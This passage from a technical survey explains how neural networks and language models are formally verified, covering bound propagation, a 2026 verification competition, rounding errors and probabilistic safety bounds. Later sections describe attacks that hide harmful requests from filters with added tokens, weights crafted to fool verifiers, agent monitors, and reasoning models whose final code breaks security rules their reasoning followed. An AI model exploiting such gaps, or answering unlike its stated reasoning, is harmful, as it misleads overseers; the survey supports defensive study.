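*Interval bound propagation* works forwards through the network, one layer at a time. To find a unit's highest possible sum, it takes the top of the range for every input with a positive weight and the bottom for every input with a negative weight. The opposite choices give the lowest sum. ReLU then turns any negative end of the range into 0.

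Bollig's three-unit network, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), outputs the larger of its two inputs. Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1 and any output of 1.2 or more is forbidden. The network is safe because the larger input is at most 1, but a verifier must prove this from the weights alone.

| Unit | Range of the sum | Range of the output |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
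| ReLU(x₂) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| ReLU(−x₂) | −1 to 0 | 0 |

Adding the intervals for the first two units and subtracting the interval for the third bounds the output between 0 and 2, which is not tight enough to prove the property. An output of 2 would require x₂ to be 0 in the first unit and 1 in the second. Interval arithmetic does not rule this out because it does not track that both units depend on the same input.

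CROWN, a 2018 method, keeps track of the inputs by using linear functions as bounds. If a unit's sum z cannot change sign, ReLU is linear over the range of z. Otherwise z runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, and the output is at most u(z − l)/(u − l), the line that joins the two ends of the graph. Any line λz with a slope λ between 0 and 1 is a lower bound.

In the example, the second unit always outputs x₂ and the third always outputs 0. Only the first unit's input can change sign, and with l = −1 and u = 1 its output is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. The network's output is therefore at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + x₂ = (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which cannot exceed 1.5. This bound is tighter than 2 because part of x₂ cancels, but it still does not exclude 1.2.

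*Alpha-CROWN* searches for the slopes λ that give the tightest limits. Suppose the specification instead requires that the output never be less than the average of the two inputs. The lower limit on the output, minus the average, is (λ − 1/2)(x₁ − x₂). With a slope of 0 or 1, this can be as low as −1/2, which is too low to prove the property. With a slope of 1/2, it is always 0, which proves it. A real network has thousands of these slopes, and the tool adjusts them all together by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights. Adjusting the slopes does not improve the limit of 1.2, because the upper line has no adjustable slope.

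Interval bounds get much looser with depth because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, replaced some of the linear bounds inside digit classifiers with intervals. This changed the final bounds by up to 5.6 for a network with four layers of 256 units, and by up to 792 for one with six.

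### Branch and bound

*Branch and bound* picks a unit whose sum may be positive or negative, treats the two possibilities as separate cases, and recalculates the bounds in each. Splitting the first unit settles the example:

- If x₁ − x₂ is at least 0, the unit copies its sum. The output is x₁ − x₂ + x₂ = x₁, which is at most 1.
- If x₁ − x₂ is below 0, the unit outputs 0. The output is x₂, which is also at most 1.

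Neither case allows 1.2, so the network is safe. If the bounds had left one case open, the verifier would have split another unit within it. In the worst case, the verifier has to check every activation pattern, as expected for an NP-complete problem. When the bounds settle a case early, it doesn't need to check the patterns within that case separately.

The verifier can also use the condition that defines a case. Suppose it has to show that the output in the first case above is at least x₂. The output is x₁, and x₁ − x₂ can be as low as −1 over all inputs between 0 and 1. But x₁ − x₂ is never negative in this case, so subtracting β(x₁ − x₂) from it for any positive β gives a valid lower limit. With β = 1 that limit is 0, as required. *Beta-CROWN* adjusts these multipliers along with the slopes. It avoids solving a linear program for each case, so a graphics processor (GPU) can handle thousands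 of cases at once.

Alpha-beta-CROWN, the tool that combines these methods, won the main annual competition every year from 2021 to 2024. Other tools search differently. Like the SAT solvers in the previous section, NeuralSAT learns from contradictions, recording combinations of active and inactive units that cannot occur. For networks with few inputs, splitting the input ranges often works better than splitting the units.

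Most tools look for a counterexample before they attempt a proof. A common method is *projected gradient descent*, which starts from an allowed input and repeatedly changes it in the direction that moves the output towards the forbidden region. If a change takes the input outside the allowed region, the method moves it back to the nearest allowed point.

### The 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that thirteen tools took part. The organisers ran every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost. Ten teams chose a machine with 32 virtual processors, 128 gigabytes of memory and a GPU with a further 24 gigabytes.

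Each instance consisted of a network, a specification and a time limit. Benchmark proposers set the time limits, which were supposed to total at most six hours per benchmark. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances and an average limit of about 140 seconds. Limits ranged from 20 seconds for small sentence classifiers to an average of 20 minutes for the largest network. A correct answer earned 10 points, an incorrect one lost 150, and "unknown" or a timeout earned nothing.

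| Tool | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta-CROWN (1st) | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck (2nd) | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT (3rd) | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT (4th) | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple (9th) | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

The winner solved 94% of the instances. SuperSimple, which one of the organisers wrote as a deliberately simple baseline, solved 46% without a GPU. It runs projected gradient descent, then CROWN, then alpha-CROWN, and leaves the instance unsolved if all three fail. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, so the more elaborate methods mainly help with proving safety.

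Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created Vibecheck, the runner-up, in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. It combines many published techniques with a GPU branch-and-bound solver that may be new. It solved only 56 fewer instances than alpha-beta-CROWN, which builds on a series of papers going back to 2018. So AI agents can already build a leading verifier, at least when they can draw on published methods.

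The totals depend heavily on one benchmark. Almost a third of the instances, 1,080, concern two sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. The winner solved all of these and SuperSimple solved 823. Without them, the winner's success rate falls slightly to 91%, but SuperSimple's falls to 32%. (The official ranking avoids this problem by giving every benchmark equal weight.)

Participants also influence what the competition measures. Anyone may propose a benchmark, and it enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it. The alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24, one of them with collaborators. In several of these, the team had removed instances that simple methods could solve, so its proposals did not necessarily make the competition easier for its tool. But a tool scores nothing on a network it cannot read, so participants have a reason to vote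 for networks their tools support. The 94% success rate is useful for comparing tools on shared problems, but it is not an estimate of how often a verifier could answer the questions people might ask about networks.

### Network sizes and input regions

Five of the benchmarks show how the size of the network and the range of allowed inputs vary.

| Networks | Parameters | Allowed inputs | Solved by the winner |
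|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers with safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | Every state within set limits, described by 2 to 6 numbers | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of 5 numbers | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | One image, with each colour value changed by at most 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
| Classifiers of indoor objects | 466,000–7.4 million | One view, with the camera moved or turned very slightly | 99 of 100 |
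| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | One image, with changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The winner proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters but failed on 77 of 200 questions about transformers roughly two thousand times smaller. Those transformers have only two or three layers and correctly classify about 60% of ordinary test images. Transformers contain more kinds of non-linear operation than ReLU networks, and a verifier has to bound each kind. The transformer benchmark also excludes questions that a method like CROWN could easily settle.

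For the image classifiers, the allowed region is a tiny fraction of all possible images. The vision transformers take images with 3,072 colour values, each on a scale with 256 levels. If each value may change by at most one level, the region contains up to 3^3072, or about 5 × 10^1465, images. That is too many to test, so only a proof can cover them all. But the region contains only about one in 10^5932 of all possible images, and proofs for 10,000 different photographs would cover only about one in 10^5928.

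The indoor benchmark allows changes that correspond to physical movement, but these are also very small, typically moving the camera by a hundredth of a millimetre or turning it by 0.00025 degrees.

Verifiers can prove properties of a whole state space when a few numbers describe the state. In the controller benchmark, each system comes with a *safety certificate*, a trained network that marks certain states as safe. The verifier checks that every marked state satisfies the safety constraints and that the system's next state is also marked. If both hold, the certificate is an inductive invariant, and the proof covers runs of any length. The winner proved six certificates correct and found counterexamples to the other six. Training a network for this purpose can therefore produce a usable invariant, at least for systems with up to six state variables.

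Two benchmarks are closely related to the theorems in earlier sections. One encodes 100 random 3-SAT formulas, with 2 to 100 variables, as ReLU networks much like those in the NP-completeness proofs. Four tools solved all of them, with a time limit that averaged 100 seconds per formula. This is consistent with the theorem, because random formulas of this size are often easy. The other benchmark consists of two-level lattice networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters. The winner solved all 32, as one might expect with so few inputs.

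The other extreme is a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers whose weights or activations take only the values 1 and −1. The winner found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances, but no tool proved any instance safe. Of the 209 instances the winner did not solve, 190 come from five benchmarks of image classifiers, including the vision transformers.

### Training networks to be verifiable

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights so that it classifies the training images correctly. *Certified training* also calculates bounds on the outputs over a small region around each image, and adds a penalty if those bounds allow a wrong answer. Training can reduce this penalty by making the network more robust, but also by finding weights for which the bounds are tight.

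Konstantin Kaulen, who wrote SuperSimple, trained six image classifiers in this way. He then used alpha-beta-CROWN to check each network's robustness on 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. In the table, "certified" means the network classified the image correctly and the verifier proved it robust.

| Images and allowed change | Network | Correct | Certified | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
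| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The verifier settled 95% of the 60,000 questions, which is impressive for an NP-complete problem. It spent about 35 days of running time on the remaining 2,994 without settling them. Because of these unsolved questions, we can't tell which network in the first two rows is better. The standard network has more certified images, but if every unsolved image turned out to be robust, the wide network would lead by 74.6% to 72.6%. Ladner and colleagues argue that verification is becoming a bottleneck for research on such networks, because better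 training is of limited use if nobody can establish the guarantees.

Training a network to be robust makes it less accurate. CIFAR-10 is an easy dataset with only ten classes, and ordinary classifiers classify well over 90% of its images correctly. The networks trained to withstand changes of 8/255 classify about 57% correctly, and the verifier can certify only about 35%.

Designers can go further and choose the whole architecture so that verification becomes a simple calculation. An upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant is enough to prove robustness, as explained earlier. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a quick limit, but it can be far too high. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but the two layers together leave the input unchanged,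 so the true constant is 1.

The product is a much better estimate if every layer nearly preserves distances. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds image classifiers from *orthogonal* matrices, which rotate or reflect their inputs without stretching them. The activation function and the other operations never increase distances either, so the network has a constant of at most 1. To certify an image, one runs the network once and checks whether the winning score leads by a large enough margin.

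With this design, Hu and colleagues trained certifiable networks with one to two billion parameters, about ten times as many as the largest in the competition, and found that robustness kept improving with size. The networks cannot use the standard form of attention because there is no simple limit on how much it can increase the distance between two inputs. LipNeXt instead mixes information between parts of an image by shifting some of the numbers to neighbouring positions.

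The guarantee covers only small changes to the image, measured by straight-line distance. One limit used for large photographs is a distance of 1. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a change of that size could alter one value completely, or shift all 150,528 values of a typical image by 0.0026 each, which is less than the step between adjacent levels on a 256-level brightness scale.

### Memory limits

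Verifying a network usually takes much more memory than running it. Standard tools keep all the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds on a single GPU. The weights of one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units take about four gigabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested whether two methods for training large models on several GPUs could remove the single-GPU memory limit.

The first method divides each layer's calculations between the GPUs. With two GPUs, it reduced the peak memory on each from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But to avoid constant communication, the GPUs had to use intervals for some of the inner layers, which caused the errors of up to 792 described above. Bounds that wide are sound but almost useless for a proof.

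The second method divides only the storage. Each GPU holds half of the weights and briefly assembles a full layer when it needs one, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. For wide networks, this reduced peak memory by 34 to 39%, as long as the verifier did not split any units.

The savings disappeared once branch and bound began. The verifier needs a separate set of adjustable slopes for every case it is processing, and these take up far more memory than the weights. For a digit classifier with 1.5 megabytes of weights, processing 4,096 cases at a time used about 1.5 gigabytes. Dividing the weights between two GPUs slightly increased this because of the extra communication. Processing 512 cases at a time used only about 0.2 gigabytes, so a verifier can save memory by processing fewer cases at a time, though it runs more slowly. Vorobyov and Ilyushin suggest dividing the slopes between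 GPUs too, but they have not tested this and never used more than two GPUs.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, so their proofs may fail for the network that runs, which uses rounded arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. The answer is 1 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit, which has too few digits to store 2^24 + 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1 in both. GPUs may add numbers in a different order each time, so the same network on the same machine can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

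Rounding can also break a property that holds for every real number. The *SoftSign* function, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x increases. In Manino, Farias and colleagues' *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), a 32-bit version gives 0.9375 for an input of 15, but about 0.93749994 for a slightly larger one.

These differences are tiny. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) provides the best measurements of how often they invalidate a proof. Murray tested a formally verified certifier that calculates exactly. For three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for distances between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6. At the usual distances, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search around the certified test images found none.

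The result changes if an attacker chooses the weights. Murray altered the same networks so that very large numbers cancel in exact arithmetic but leave large rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. The altered digit classifier still got 98.33% of test images right, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of these, Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. For the most complex of the three networks, 370 certificates (7.9%) were false. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently depending on the hardware or software that runs them, which misled every verifier they tested. Rounding is therefore a serious problem mainly when a network comes from an untrusted source.

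A verifier can allow for rounding by calculating how far rounding could move the outputs anywhere in the region, then requiring a correspondingly larger margin. Murray's certifier does this in milliseconds per image and loses few certificates except on CIFAR-10. The method works because the certifier's underlying check is simple. ERAN, another tool that allows for rounding, lost most of its certificates on most of the same networks.

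General software verifiers can instead check the program that implements the network. Manino and colleagues tried eight of these tools on 912 pieces of neural network code, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11% and an incorrect one for 3%. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

### Incorrect results and unchecked proofs

Rounding also makes competitions difficult to judge. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small margin, such as an input just outside the allowed region. One tool could therefore prove a property while another refuted it, and both results would be correct under the rules.

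In 2026 the input had to satisfy the constraints exactly. The organisers ran the network on it with a fixed version of standard software and checked the output. If the output was in the forbidden region, the counterexample was valid and refuted any claim that the network was safe. If the output missed the region by at most 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but the result did not count against tools that had claimed a proof. Suppose outputs of 1 or more are forbidden and a tool submits an input for which the network outputs 0.99995. That tool and another that claims to have proved safety both receive 10 points, even though their results contradict each other.

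Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect result, counting violations reported without a valid counterexample. Agate had 955, mainly because of a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, 86 of them on the sentence classifiers, and nnenum had 58. The winner made one error, on a benchmark designed to catch such mistakes, and the penalty kept it from placing first on that benchmark.

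That benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples placed where projected gradient descent is unlikely to find them. The winner found 45, Vibecheck 39 and PyRAT 7. SuperSimple, which relies on projected gradient descent, found none. The failure of a standard search to find a counterexample is therefore weak evidence that a network is safe.

The competition accepts a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while the winner proved 123. No other tool refuted the remaining 77, so ACT received full marks. Its proofs may be correct, but ACT gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. An error on this benchmark would also be hard to expose, because its creators had removed every image for which a long gradient search found a counterexample.

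SobolBox samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer acknowledges that this is unsound, but the organisers credited SobolBox with 204 proofs and penalised it for only two incorrect results.

The hardware competition in the previous section avoids this difficulty for its bit-level safety problems by requiring certificates that a separate program checks. Researchers have begun to produce similar certificates for neural networks, and Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal.

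## Attempts to prove properties of language models

A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try every input, because any input it skips could cause a violation. At 1,000 prompts per second, trying every two-token prompt would take about four months, and trying every three-token prompt would take more than 30,000 years. A verifier therefore has to analyze the weights or give a weaker guarantee than a full proof.

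The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) examines language models as large as Meta's Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, about 500 times as many. Some models with published weights are more than ten times larger than Llama 3.3.

Language models are transformers, and the winning verifier often failed on even the competition's small vision transformers, which are about a millionth the size of Llama 3.3. These vision transformers divide each image into 4 or 16 patches, which serve as tokens, while Llama 3.3 can process about 128,000 tokens at once. Ladner and colleagues report that the designers had already simplified the vision transformers to make them easier to verify. For example, the designers replaced layer normalisation, which rescales numbers by an amount that depends on the input, with a version that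 uses fixed amounts.

### Tighter bounds for attention

When the input may vary, a verifier usually has only a range for each attention score. It must determine how low or high the average of the values, weighted by e^score, can go.

Suppose three positions have the values 0, 1 and 5, and each e^score lies between 1 and 2. A crude method finds the smallest weight for each position separately. That weight is 1/5, when the position's own e^score is 1 and the other two are 2, so the average is at least 1/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 5 = 1.2. But the positions with values 1 and 5 can't have their smallest weights at the same time, because each minimum requires the other position's e^score to be 2. The true minimum is 1.4, when e^score is 2 for the values 0 and 1 and 1 for the value 5.

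*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) proves that the softmax-weighted average can always be minimized by putting every score at one end of its range, because raising one position's score moves the average steadily towards that position's value. If we sort the positions by value from lowest to highest, the minimum occurs when every score up to some dividing point is as high as possible and every later score is as low as possible. With 128 positions, the verifier has to compare only 129 cases instead of 2^128.

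The tests used small image classifiers with one attention block. For a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s using 16 patches, with each pixel changed by up to 0.03, CROWN certified 20.3% of the correctly classified images and the new method certified 77.8%. For all ten digits, CROWN certified 0.1% and the new method 1.2%. On some small attention blocks, the new method certified more cases in under a tenth of a second than branch and bound did with a limit of ten minutes.

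Any method that gives a better bound must use information beyond the values and the separate score ranges, such as the fact that some scores rise and fall together. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi did not test deep transformers, in which the ranges from one block become the inputs to the next and errors can accumulate.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also calculates bounds on attention, but uses them to check explanations of how a transformer works. Researchers often observe which positions receive the most attention on a single input. The bounds can show whether the same positions receive the most attention for every input in a small region around the original.

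These proofs do not rely on finiteness, since they treat pixels and scores as real numbers with infinitely many possible values. The shape of the softmax function reduces the computation they require. A small region around an input is also less meaningful for text than for images. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, and most points near that list correspond to no token, while inserting the token "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Agarwal and colleagues raise a similar objection to limiting a language model's Lipschitz constant, because the limit applies to distances between lists of numbers rather than differences between texts. It also prevents the model from focusing its attention sharply.

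### Translation into weighted automata

A *weighted automaton* is a finite automaton with a number on each transition. To find the weight of a text, one multiplies the numbers along each path that reads the text and adds up the results. For example, an automaton with one state might produce "a" with probability 0.5, produce "b" with probability 0.3 and stop with probability 0.2. The text "ab" then has probability 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03. Standard algorithms can check many properties of weighted automata, so a small one that closely imitated a language model would be useful for verifying the model.

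Agarwal and colleagues describe a two-step translation for a one-layer transformer. They first turn attention into a recurrent network that keeps a running average of the values and a running total of the weights. Their formula divides by the total twice, which is easy to correct. A larger problem is that the weights depend on the last token, which the recurrent network has not yet read, so it would need separate totals for every possible last token.

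The second step builds a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the network's output for the combined text. If every row is a combination of the same r rows, an automaton with r states can reproduce the network's outputs exactly for texts up to the chosen length. If this is only approximately true, the automaton approximates those outputs, and Agarwal and colleagues bound the error.

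With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and beginnings and endings of at most two tokens, the table has about 10^20 entries, and computing each one requires running the network. Agarwal and colleagues have not tried the method on a real transformer, and they leave open what kind of automaton would be needed to approximate one.

A finite number of states would be useful here, because a verifier could list and search the states of a small automaton. The automaton would be small because of regularities in the model's behaviour, since the computer's finite memory guarantees only an automaton far too large to list.

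### Proofs based on a model's mechanism

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of how a trained network computes its answers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used an explanation of how small transformers work to shorten proofs about them. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64^4, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so they could also test each transformer on all of them.

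The transformers had learned to pay most attention to the largest number and then copy it. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so a number gets nearly 500 times as much attention as one that is 5 smaller.

| Method of proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2^25 | 95.31% |
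| Check combinations of two numbers | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on one component | 2^21 | 0.0003% |

The proof in the second row needs to consider only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For example, if the input is 10, 20, 50, 30, attention mixes the contributions of the four numbers, so the model answers 50 if it also does so for every input made by replacing either the 10 or the 20 with another number from the list. The full argument also covers different orders. The proof takes about four million times fewer operations than testing every input, and it guarantees an accuracy less than five percentage points lower.

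The proof in the third row also uses the fact that much smaller numbers receive very little attention. It assumes the worst case for these numbers as a group, which saves another factor of 16 but lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 percentage points.

Even with the 95.31% bound, the model might be wrong on nearly 800,000 inputs. A bound on average accuracy is therefore much weaker than a safety proof, which must hold for every input.

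The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger models is that small unexplained errors accumulate. Gross and colleagues tried replacing each of four matrices with a simpler approximation. The errors largely cancelled in the actual model, but a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination of errors unless that combination can be ruled out. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude too large, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small, and they suggest that researchers may have to settle for arguments about typical errors, which would not be proofs.

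*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents these proofs as a way to judge explanations of networks, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound or a shorter proof. But people had to write each proof by hand, and *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) looks for a way to automate them. It uses a *crosscoder*, a second network that describes the activity in several layers of a model as a sum of simpler features. If the features acted independently, a proof could consider them one at a time, so the paper measures how much they interact and trains crosscoders to reduce this interaction. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, keeping only the strongest feature at each unit of one layer preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance, compared with 10% without this training. The bounds were informative for single layers but too loose to guarantee anything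 about the whole model.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) proves that a language model the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) closes quotation marks correctly on a declared set of prompts. But the proof concerns a component that the researchers built and added to the model, and the original mechanism remains alongside it. They also found a counterexample outside that set of prompts.

The proof in the first row of the table consists of trying every input, so it relies only on the number of inputs being finite. This was feasible only for inputs of up to four numbers, since ten numbers would give about 10^18 inputs. The shorter proofs use what the researchers had learned about the mechanism to avoid listing whole inputs, but they still list pairs or triples from a finite vocabulary. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10^10 pairs and 10^15 triples.

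### Failure rates from random tests

Random tests can put an upper bound on a model's failure rate even if nobody can prove that the model never fails. Suppose a model fails each test with probability p, independently of the others. It then passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, which is below 5% if p is greater than about 3/n. After n tests without a failure, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. This means that the procedure sets the bound too low at most 5% of the time.

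Three thousand successful tests give an upper limit on the failure rate of one in a thousand. A limit of one in a billion needs about three billion tests, which would take almost a year at 100 tests per second. A model within that limit could still fail ten times a day if it answered ten billion prompts a day.

This calculation would work equally well for an infinite set of inputs, so finiteness plays no part in it.

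### Searching the tree of responses

Language models usually pick each token at random, using probabilities they calculate from the text so far. The possible responses to one prompt form a tree in which each branch adds a token. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) searches this tree for harmful responses. The method first compares the model's internal activity on 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to find a direction associated with harm. The search then favours branches that are both likely and close to that direction, and adds the probability of each harmful response it finds to a running total. This total can never exceed the true probability of harm, so it is a valid lower bound even if the search misses most of the harmful responses.

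In one experiment, a three-billion-parameter version of Llama was asked for the ingredients of an explosive. A response counted as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. With a limit of 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling produced about 70 responses, none of them harmful, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 5.2% for the probability of harm. With the same limit, the tree search proved that the probability was at least 4 × 10^−7. If the true probability were that low, ordinary sampling would need more than two million responses, on average, to find a harmful one.

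This is a big improvement, but only in the lower bound. The search can prove that a model sometimes produces harmful responses, but not that it is safe. The upper bound of 5.2% still comes from ordinary sampling.

Wadhwa and colleagues compute both lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's response is acceptable. Their tool, BEAVER, always explores the most probable unfinished response next, and it tracks the total probability of acceptable, unacceptable and unexplored responses. If these totals are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the probability of an acceptable response must lie between 0.6 and 0.7. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of exploration resolves every response above a given probability with fewer runs of the model.

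A prompt counts as safe if the probability of an acceptable response is at least 90%, and risky otherwise. The table shows how many of 300 prompts BEAVER and ordinary sampling could each classify in a test of toxic language.

| Model | BEAVER: risky | safe | unresolved | Sampling: risky | safe | unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 281 | 1 | 18 | 52 | 0 | 248 |
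| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 262 | 0 | 38 | 32 | 0 | 268 |
| Qwen 3, 30 billion | 93 | 74 | 133 | 4 | 64 | 232 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 279 | 1 | 20 | 34 | 0 | 266 |

BEAVER needed an average of 511 runs of Llama 3.3 per prompt and took about two minutes, while sampling used 2,328 runs. Each run calculates the probabilities for one more token. Wadhwa and colleagues also implemented Nazeri and colleagues' method and tested it with the same budget. It classified fewer prompts as risky and none as safe.

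These results are sound, and they concern a model with 70 billion parameters, far larger than the verifiers in the competition can handle. But they are much narrower, because each covers only one prompt and responses of at most 32 tokens. A "safe" prompt may also still produce a toxic response one time in ten. To prove a failure rate of at most one in a billion, BEAVER would have to resolve all but a billionth of the probability. In the toxicity test on Llama 3.3, it left an average of 21% unresolved. The number of branches that matter also grows with the length of the response.

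BEAVER can also test whether a model's written reasoning is a reliable guide to its answer. Wadhwa and colleagues tested two reasoning models on code security and selected the cases in which the code drafted in the reasoning met the security rules. BEAVER proved that the final answer had more than a 10% chance of breaking the rules in 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other.

These results depend little on finiteness. Each response has a maximum length, so the tree is finite and the search would eventually give the exact probability. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^160 possible responses of 32 tokens. A few hundred runs are useful only because the model assigns most of the probability to relatively few responses.

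### Inputs chosen by an adversary

A limit on the failure rate holds only for the distribution of prompts that the testers sampled. Suppose a model fails whenever a prompt begins with a particular sequence of ten tokens. If the testers choose tokens uniformly at random, only one prompt in 10^50 begins that way, so the model will almost certainly pass three billion tests. The testers can then correctly conclude that it fails on fewer than one in a billion random prompts, even though an attacker who knows the sequence can make it fail every time.

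An attacker can look for prompts that ordinary users would never write, so sampling more realistic prompts does not solve the problem. Testers can include known attacks in the distribution, as Wadhwa and colleagues did by combining ordinary requests with instructions designed to make a model misbehave. In their privacy test, they showed with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the combinations were risky for every model. This is strong evidence that the models were unsafe, but a rate close to zero would have shown only that attacks from that collection rarely worked.

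Some guarantees cover an adversary, but only one with limited options. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi cite Erase-and-Check, a 2024 method that protects a model with a safety filter. An attacker might hide a harmful request from the filter by adding up to 20 meaningless tokens at the end. The method deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 20, and runs the filter on every version. One of these versions is the original request, so if the filter recognises that request as harmful, the attack must fail.

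This guarantee requires the added text to have a finite number of possible lengths, because the method tries each one. For up to 20 added tokens, it has to check only 21 versions of the prompt, however many texts an attacker could add. If the attacker could insert the 20 tokens anywhere in a prompt, the method would have to check about 7 × 10^20 versions for a prompt of 100 tokens. The guarantee does not cover how the model responds to prompts that pass the filter.

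### Specifying harm

All these methods need a rule for deciding whether an output is acceptable. Wadhwa and colleagues, for example, use the rule "The response contains none of these 3,294 email addresses" in their privacy test. No condition on tokens is equivalent to "The response causes no harm", because harm depends on what happens after the model produces the text. The same instructions for taking a medicine may help one patient and injure another who has an allergy that the prompt did not mention, but a condition on tokens has the same result in both cases.

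The number of possible responses is finite, so people could in principle label each one as acceptable or unacceptable. Even if they had time, the medical instructions would pose the same difficulty, because one label cannot be right for both patients.

Even a verifier that could check all 10^5000 prompts would therefore still need a *proxy*, a precise condition that roughly matches what people care about. Simple proxies can be very rough. One of the three chemicals on Nazeri and colleagues' list is the acid in vinegar, so a response that names it in a cleaning tip would count as harmful, while one that described the listed chemicals without naming them would not. The rule about email addresses also misses addresses written with "at" instead of the @ symbol.

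More flexible proxies are harder to trust. For toxic language, Wadhwa and colleagues use a neural network to score each response and count scores of 0.5 or more as toxic. A proof then shows how often the model produces text that this network classifies as toxic, including any text it misclassifies. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that ordinary safety tests depend on the same proxies, but an error in the proxy matters more if people treat the result as a proof of safety.

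One can write precise rules about an AI agent's actions instead of its text, such as "never send an email to an address outside the company". Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi list several monitoring tools that enforce such rules while an agent runs. Like a verified kernel, a monitor can enforce the email rule without a proof about the model's weights, but it will still let through a harmful email to a colleague.

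## Arguments about superintelligence that appeal to undecidability or to finiteness

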